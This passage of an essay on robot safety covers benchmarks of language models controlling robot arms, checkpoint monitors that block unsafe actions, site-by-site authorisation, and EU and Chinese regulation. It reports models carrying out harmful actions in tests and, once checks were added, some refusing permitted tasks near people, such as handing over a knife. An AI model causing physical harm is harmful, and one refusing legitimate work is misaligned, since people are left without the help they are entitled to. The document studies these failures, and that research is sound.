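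The 164 test cases were designed to be difficult, every picture contained something forbidden, and the models pointed at pictures without moving anything, so those percentages can't be read as failure rates for robots at work. Still, the test shows that a limit that is clear to an engineer can be unreliable when written in a prompt, because the model has to make the judgments needed to apply it, such as estimating the weight of a box.

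The models did far better with text than with video. The top three averaged 92.3% at naming the most likely injury in a written scene, but on video GPT-5's accuracy fell by 40 points and Claude Opus 4.1's by 27. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which matters because a robot often needs a small, fast model on board. Training can help a lot. Jindal and colleagues trained one of Google's robotics models on only 200 extra examples, in which the model listed every object and checked each against the limit, and its violation rate fell below those of all its rivals.

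Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. At the same time, Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests the planning model as a supervisor. The planning model must refuse unsafe actions by the model that moves the robot, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person when it is unsure. Parada's announcement describes these tests, but the scores are in a separate technical report.

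The ability to ask for help may prove the most useful of these, for instance when a delivery robot can't tell whether a man on the pavement is ill or asleep.

### Checking every action

Outside researchers have tested ER 2 with a constitution in its prompt. In *Refusals That Bend*, Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) gave it 1,121 instructions labelled unsafe in an earlier dataset. They counted 846 refusals, about three in four, including plans that removed the hazard. Some refusals depended on irrelevant details of the scene, so a robot that passes a test in one kitchen may fail it in another.

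In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let six of the latest general-purpose models control robot arms and judged what the arms did. They counted both actual harm and potential harm, such as carrying a knife over somebody's hand. Harm rates ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on a real arm. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water when told to, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Most of the stronger models' mistakes came from careless planning, which suggests that the models didn't take safety into account unless someone brought it up. Few came from hidden malicious instructions or from forgetting something the user had said earlier.

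Zhu and colleagues then added a written safety policy and three checkpoints, which work like this:

1. Before the robot starts, a checkpoint reviews the instruction together with the current camera images, and can cancel the task.
2. Before each action, another reviews what the planning model proposes to do. If it rejects the action, the planner has to find another way.
3. Before the gripper opens or pours something, a third looks again, since a release that was safe when the movement began may no longer be.

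At each checkpoint, a small, fast model gives the proposal a safety score, and ordinary software blocks anything that scores at or below a set threshold. The planner therefore gets permission for only one task, one action or one release at a time, rather than general permission to move the arm.

On the real arm, each model tried 13 tasks once.

| Model | Harmful runs without the policy and checks | Harmful runs with them |
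|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

This is encouraging, but 13 runs are very few. A robot that did harm in one of every five runs, on average, would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 without doing any. The simulated tests were larger, with 276 runs for each model. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%, partly because it sometimes seemed to ignore the policy. Zhu and colleagues considered it too expensive to test every component separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the written rules and how much from the checkpoints. The checks added less than 2% to the time that two of the models took in simulation, so the delay is not a good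 reason to leave them out.

On the real arm, none of the four models with clean records ever managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or hand someone a small knife. They sometimes raised the arm and then gave up, and often never began. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had seldom declined such tasks. Refusing to work near people is safe, but it makes a robot useless as a carer. The four models completed the other 11 tasks safely with the policy and checks in place.

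### Language above, force limits below

A robot's makers can combine a constitution with engineered limits. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. Parada also describes combining traditional physical safety measures with safeguards for the AI.

Suppose a robot is taking soup to a patient. The upper layer, a language model, should detect that the soup is boiling or that the patient is not allowed to eat. Below it, a conventional controller with a safety-rated scanner slows the arm as somebody approaches and limits how hard it can push. The controller does not use the constitution. If the model commands the arm to swing at full speed, the controller overrides the command. But the controller would not stop the arm from slowly pouring boiling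 soup into someone's lap.

The arrangement works only if the lower layer is independent. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear, but this relies on a language model recognising the person. Google DeepMind described the equivalent feature in the previous generation as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A company that installed such a robot would still need a safety-rated sensor to do the same job.

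Google DeepMind, the company that has done the most to develop robot constitutions, also limits the model's task by contract, and it doesn't yet ask anyone to rely on a constitution where lives are at stake. Its *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's uses and limitations, forbids safety-critical work in healthcare, transportation, and other areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read strictly, that rules out a good deal of what people want general-purpose robots for, including much of the work in a hospital.

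### An 84% score and a one-in-a-million failure rate

Jindal and colleagues hope that better models will eventually meet the standards used to rate safety functions. In most industrial robots, each such function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By that standard, a model that disagrees with people on 16 questions out of 100 seems far too unreliable.

However, the two figures measure different things. The benchmark score is a share of questions, so it depends on which questions the researchers chose and doesn't reflect how often a robot would meet such cases. It also counts all mistakes equally, so refusing to cut a banana lowers a model's score as much as agreeing to cut a hand. The failure rate measures only how many times per hour a mechanism fails to do the job that engineers gave it, so a scanner could run for a million hours without a fault while the robot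 served peanuts to everyone.

To compare them, we need to know how often dangerous instructions come up. Suppose a household robot gets 20 instructions an hour, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and the model approves 15% of the dangerous ones. It would then approve about 3,000 dangerous instructions in a million hours. I made these numbers up, and most of those approvals might hurt nobody, but only very favourable numbers would bring the result close to one in a million hours.

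Testing alone could hardly prove that a model was that reliable. To be 95% confident that failures happen less than once in a million hours, engineers would need about three million hours without a failure, which would take one robot over 340 years. A fleet could accumulate those hours faster, but the company would have to start again whenever it changed the model in a way that might affect safety. Robots that use the same model also tend to share its errors, whereas a worn brake affects only one robot. If the model misidentifies a certain cleaning fluid as juice, every robot that uses it will make the same mistake.

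It therefore makes sense to use rated controls for the few dangers that engineers can define exactly, such as crushing somebody, and the language model for the many they can't. An 84% filter on those other dangers is much better than none, provided nobody removes the rated controls because of it.

### Permission for one robot at one site

Even with both layers, someone must decide what a general-purpose robot may do in a particular building. In September 2026, Eide and Holt proposed a system for this in *ARC*. Their principle is that being able to do a task doesn't give a robot permission to do it. First, the robot's AI model would take the ASIMOV-Agentic tests. Independent reviewers would then assess the complete robot, and finally the site's operator and a named person would authorise that robot for one kind of task at that site. A robot authorised to deliver meals in a care home would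 not be allowed to help residents out of bed, or to deliver meals somewhere else.

In Eide and Holt's example, a meal-delivery robot starts with provisional authorisation and close supervision. To earn more independence, it must work for at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, follow its fallback procedure correctly at least 98% of the time, and have no unresolved serious incident. Later failures would reduce its independence automatically. Robots that physically assist people would always need live supervision, and a good record in a care home wouldn't count towards working in private houses.

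This is bounded task design for a machine without a built-in task. People set the boundary for each site and can move it as evidence comes in. Unlike a single certificate, this approach also deals with companies' continual updates to the models.

Eide and Holt admit that nobody has validated their numbers, and the numbers need work. A limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows one in 400 hours. If interventions happen at random, a robot that needs three times that many would still pass about one time in five. Eide and Holt also overstate the case for their system. In one example, a care home resident asks a robot for insulin, and the robot should refuse and call a nurse. They say that ASIMOV-2.0 showed leading models failing at this more than 30% of the time, but that figure comes from models pointing at objects a robot shouldn't pick up, which is unrelated to who may hand out medicine.

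They also have an interest in the outcome, because both write for Wybe Labs, which drafted the second and third layers of the scheme and could benefit if regulators or hospitals adopted them. That doesn't make the idea wrong, and they present it as a proposal for comment. The argument for site-by-site permission doesn't depend on their tests. A hospital could apply it now by writing down which robot may do which job on which ward, and who is responsible for it.

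## What each view asks of makers, operators and the law

A hospital can decide which robots to allow on its wards, but patients and pedestrians usually have no say in which robots they encounter, so they depend on the law to keep dangerous ones away. Lawmakers would have quite different work under each view.

### Testing judgement or testing limits

If robots carried moral rules, a regulator would have to test their judgement by giving each robot unfamiliar cases and comparing its decisions with the right ones. A driving examiner knows that a learner should stop at a red light, but to decide what a robot should do when a patient refuses a pill, the regulator would have to ask a panel of people, who would sometimes disagree. If the panel split six to four, it seems harsh to fail a robot for agreeing with the four. The fair test cases are therefore those on which people largely agree, which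 are also the cases where a robot needs judgement least.

Someone would also have to decide the content of the rules. If manufacturers do it, a robot's policy on overriding patients becomes a product feature. Leaving it to the regulator means that a government agency sets the moral rules for every robot in the country. Either way, someone has to control later changes, since even a well-meant amendment can make a robot's decisions worse, as Sermanet and colleagues found when they amended Asimov's laws.

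It is also unclear who should be responsible when a robot's verdict is wrong. A nurse who makes a reasonable decision that turns out badly is usually not negligent, while a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product no matter how careful it was. Neither negligence nor product liability fits well when a robot makes a defensible decision with a terrible result, because a machine can't be negligent and its maker will insist that nothing was defective.

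If tasks are bounded, regulators test the limits, which inspectors already know how to do. They must also approve how and where the robot is used, and do so again when either changes. Makers are responsible for limits that were wrong or didn't hold, and operators are responsible for using the robot outside them. This approach involves more paperwork but fewer philosophical questions. Its weakness, as the Cruise collision showed, is that the limits and fallbacks may be wrong.

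### Five principles for people

The best-known attempt to write rules for people instead of robots came from Britain. In September 2010 two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences. The group wrote five principles and put them online in 2011. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints them. In short:

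1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as is practicable.
3. Robots are products, so their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
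5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group considered and rejected Asimov's laws. It doubted that a robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, but its main objection was that the laws address robots "as if they were people". Bryson and Winfield were both members, and Winfield later built a robot that followed a version of the First Law. Winfield's robot is compatible with the group's approach, since rules for people don't forbid programming some ethics into a robot.

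The commentary on the principles is more specific than the principles. The EPSRC group deleted a phrase that would have let owners fit robots with self-defence devices, such as built-in tasers against thieves. To make the fifth principle work, the group proposed a register of who is responsible for each robot, so that anyone a robot injured would know whom to approach first. It preferred to treat robots like cars rather than dogs, because Britain records who is responsible for each car and kept no such record for dogs. Formosa and Ryan later compared robots to dogs, whose owners answer for their bites.

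The principles never became law, but a British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporated them. The industry group Silicon Valley Robotics also adapted them as its own five laws, which appear in Robohub's *What is good robot design*. This American version dropped the exception for national security and added that robots should not misrepresent their capabilities.

Boddington (2017), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that the principles rely on too simple an idea of safety. Nobody can say whether a robot does a task safely without knowing what the task is, and in a place like a hospital even the staff may not fully know. She imagines a robot that helps elderly patients to drink. It never spills, never scalds anyone and never gives too much. But patients now drink more, so some wet their beds. Nurses fit them with catheters, and some never regain bladder control.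 Others fall on the way to the toilet, and all these harms become more common as the robot gets better at its job.

This is a serious problem for bounded task design, because the robot stays within all its limits while the ward gets more dangerous. Moral rules in the robot would probably not help, because a robot with a duty to prevent harm would still offer a thirsty patient a drink. A trial on one ward might help if someone counted the falls before the hospital bought a hundred more robots. A safety certificate from the factory can't replace such a trial. Boddington recommends this kind of testing and wants makers and hospitals to work out together who is responsible for what.

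She also warns that robots change what people consider a failure. Managers call it neglect when a care assistant leaves a patient without water, but they may call it a technical fault when a robot does, and perhaps nobody will feel responsible for the patient. She thinks naming a single responsible person may be unrealistic in such a setting. The EPSRC group partly anticipated this by allowing designers and users to share liability.

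*Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* objects instead that the principles don't clearly define a robot and so may not suit later technology. This objection still applies, because the language model that controls a robot may be on a distant server, belong to another company and change overnight. An injured person couldn't use a register entry for the robot's body to find out who had changed the model.

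### What European law requires

European Union law also treats robots as products. Its new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, contains a clause that a defender of bounded tasks could have drafted. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Software that performs a safety function must also allow the recording of data about its safety decisions, and those records have to last for a year. (Lawyers could argue about whether "self-evolving" covers a language model that stops learning before it leaves the factory.)

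The regulation doesn't require any machine to have moral principles. The closest requirement is that machines, where relevant, respond to people "adequately and appropriately". This resembles Murphy and Woods's second law and is about as hard to test.

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which the European Commission has recognised for that purpose. In May 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) warned that until harmonised standards are available, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, must also consider the state of science and technology. Makers of factory arms can use ISO 10218, but makers of humanoids have much less guidance.

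The EU's AI Act originally added a second set of requirements. It listed machinery in Section A, so a robot's AI had to meet the Act's own technical requirements if it counted as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), moved machinery to Section B when it came into force on 27 July. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that those technical requirements no longer apply directly to machinery and that, in principle, manufacturers don't need a separate assessment under the AI Act. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead.

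Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, call this a two-year limbo. They imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes. No record shows the driver or a safety representative why it failed.

Their worry is reasonable but partly misplaced. The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements for products still in Section A to 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so those requirements would not have applied to a forklift left in that section before then. The Machinery Regulation's rule on records may also cover the forklift's braking software, but manufacturers have to produce those records for national authorities, not for drivers. Whether workers lose any protection will depend on what the Commission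 writes and whether it finishes on time.

Some of the AI Act still applies to robots. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the amendment didn't postpone the transparency duties for AI that interacts directly with people. Makers of a talking robot may therefore have to ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, as it usually will be with a humanoid.

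The rules on compensation are changing too. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Several of the changes matter for robots:

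- Software counts as a product, so the company that supplied a robot's language model can be liable as well as the company that built the robot.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that arrives in a later update, if the maker controls the update.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. It can presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if the technology is so complex that the injured person would struggle to prove one that seems likely.

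The presumption about mandatory rules is easier to apply to limits than to moral principles. An injured person needs little more than a measurement to establish a defect if the robot exceeded a compulsory force limit. If the robot followed a moral principle to a bad conclusion, both sides will need expert witnesses. The directive covers makers, importers and some sellers, but not the hospital or family that uses the robot, whose liability depends mostly on national law.

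### A robot that falls when it stops

Stopping is the safe fallback for most factory robots, but a humanoid falls over if its motors lose power. Older safety rules didn't have to cover this problem.

If a humanoid robot 1.7 metres tall and weighing 60 kilograms topples stiffly from standing after its emergency stop has worked, its head hits the floor at about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. This speed is √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), assuming the robot's weight is spread evenly along its height. It is 28 times the top speed at which ISO 10218 allows small robots a lower reliability rating.

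Makers could have the robot crouch or sit before it cuts the power. But then its balance software, leg motors and battery all have to keep working during an emergency, so they become part of the safety function and need a reliability rating too. That rating is hard to achieve for balance software, which many companies now train instead of writing by hand.

ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that balance actively. Even when manufacturers can use it, it won't settle what a humanoid may do in a home. *Humanoid robot datasets*, a page from the German standards body DIN, gives January 2026 as the starting date of a separate ISO project on the data used for humanoids.

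### China's plan for humanoids

China has gone furthest towards mandatory rules specifically for humanoid robots. In August 2026 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total, and that the ministry wanted the capacity to deploy them by the ten thousand.

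On 2 December the ministry proposed plans for nine mandatory national standards. *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (MIIT, 2026) invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to begin these projects. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that eight of the nine deal with subjects such as electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, data recording and sensitive personal data.

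The ninth covers ethics. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, list what it would require:

- The robot must keep indicating that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- The user must actively confirm intimate physical contact.
- The user must be able to switch off the robot's emotional mode with one touch.
- Each robot must carry a unique code that nobody can alter.
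- The robot must protect privacy automatically in private settings, store biometric data in encrypted form and delete data within set times. When someone scraps the robot, its data must be destroyed for good.

The robot could meet all of these specific design requirements without a single moral concept. An inspector can press the switch and check that the emotional mode ends, or try to get a hug without confirming it. The reasons for the requirements are moral. Stan quotes the ministry's concern about "the distortion of human-robot emotional bonds", which it considers a threat to dignity. But officials and drafters, rather than the robot, do the reasoning about dignity. Wallach and Allen would call this operational morality.

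The plan also takes two ideas from the EPSRC group, which asked in 2010 whether robots should have visible bar codes and whether people should be able to look up who was responsible for a robot. Stan reports that the Chinese code is meant to trace any ethics incident to whoever is responsible. Somebody would have to keep a register up to date when robots change hands for this to work.

Two other provisions are much less precise. The standard would limit what The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) calls "excessive emotional companionship", and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. "Excessive" raises the same difficulty as "harm" in Asimov's First Law, since an hour of conversation a day might be too much for one person and a great comfort to another. The drafters could instead ban behaviour that an inspector can observe, such as a robot pleading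 with its owner not to switch it off. The EPSRC group similarly found its principle about illusions of emotion the hardest to word.

Even the precise requirements will need exceptions. A patient who is unconscious on the floor can't confirm that a robot may touch her, and an old man who slips in the shower may not have time to. Users could give permission in advance for emergencies, but then the robot has to recognise an emergency. The constant reminder that a robot is a robot also may not tell buyers whether a remote worker is looking through its cameras, which some would most like to know.

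China's science ministry published a different kind of document, ethical guidelines for robot research, two days before the notice. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) summarises the guidelines, under which developers should put people first, protect privacy and uphold fairness. Nobody could test a robot for "putting people first", but the guidelines also call for markers that identify the machine as a robot and a way to interrupt it by hand, both of which can be tested. So China also has general principles, but it addresses them to researchers and is turning some of them into engineering requirements. Stan notes that the humanoid makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the ethics standard. These companies know what is feasible, but they also have an interest in rules that their own robots already meet.

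### A humanoid for "general household help"

Suppose a company wants to sell the 60-kilogram humanoid to families in Europe and describes its intended use as "general household help". That description covers almost everything people do at home, so the Machinery Regulation's ban on acting beyond a "defined task" would have little effect.

The regulation might not even apply, because it excludes household appliances that EU law on electrical or radio equipment already covers. That exclusion makes sense for a food mixer, but it is much harder to say whether a machine that walks, climbs stairs and handles knives is a household appliance.

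Approving the robot one task at a time would take too long. Say the company lists 40 chores, 25 kinds of risky object and 4 kinds of household, such as one with a toddler or a frail grandparent. That gives 4,000 combinations. An engineer who spent one working day on each would need about 18 years. The list would still leave out chores done at the same time, such as answering the door while holding a hot pan.

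Boddington's point about hidden tasks also applies here. A home help who does the laundry may notice that an old man hasn't changed his clothes for a week and ring his daughter, though this isn't in the job description. A robot could do the laundry perfectly and still leave the family less informed than before.

A home also has no operator in the usual sense, because it lacks a hospital's managers, maintenance staff and accident book. Under Eide and Holt's scheme, a site operator and a named person authorise each robot. In a private house the customer would be both, and a customer who bought the robot to save work will not want to write a risk assessment.

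The company could do better by setting limits on hazards instead of approving chores. It might forbid the robot to lift a person, hold a blade while a child is in the room, or carry anything hotter than 50 degrees within 1.5 metres of anybody. These limits would apply to all 40 chores and to any that nobody listed. A thermometer in the gripper can help enforce the heat limit. The blade limit depends on the robot recognising knives and children, and the leading AI models of 2025 often broke simpler limits in tests, so a cautious company would not let the first version handle knives.

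The moral-rules view is attractive here because designers are least able to foresee what a robot will face in a home. But reasonable parents disagree about what to allow, a problem that hospitals largely avoid. One parent may let an eight-year-old use the cooker while another forbids it. A robot with a single built-in view would overrule some of its owners. If each family could set the rules, no family would use the robot in the form the regulator tested.

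| Stage | Robot with moral rules | Robot with bounded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Publish the rules and test the robot's judgement on unfamiliar household cases | Publish the permitted chores and hazard limits, and test each limit and fallback, including falls |
| In use | Record the robot's reasons, and test again whenever the rules or the model change | Switch on only the chores that suit the home, and approve new ones before adding them |
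| After an injury | Ask whether the decision was reasonable, and whether the rules or the model caused it | Check whether the robot stayed within its limits, and whether the limits were adequate |

A 78-year-old owner might ask her robot to hold a stepladder while she changes a light bulb. A robot with moral rules has to weigh her independence against the risk of a fall. It may offer to change the bulb itself, then hold the ladder if she insists. If she falls anyway, the court will hear from experts about whether a sensible carer would have agreed to help, and they may well disagree.

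Holding ladders isn't on the bounded-task robot's list, so it refuses and offers to telephone a neighbour. The user climbs up alone and falls, perhaps harder than she would have with the robot's help. The company can show that the robot kept to its limits, which is a good but incomplete defence. In deciding how much safety she was entitled to expect, the court will also consider how the company presented the product, and the company advertised general household help on the box. A company that has approved 40 chores would be wise to list them on the box instead.
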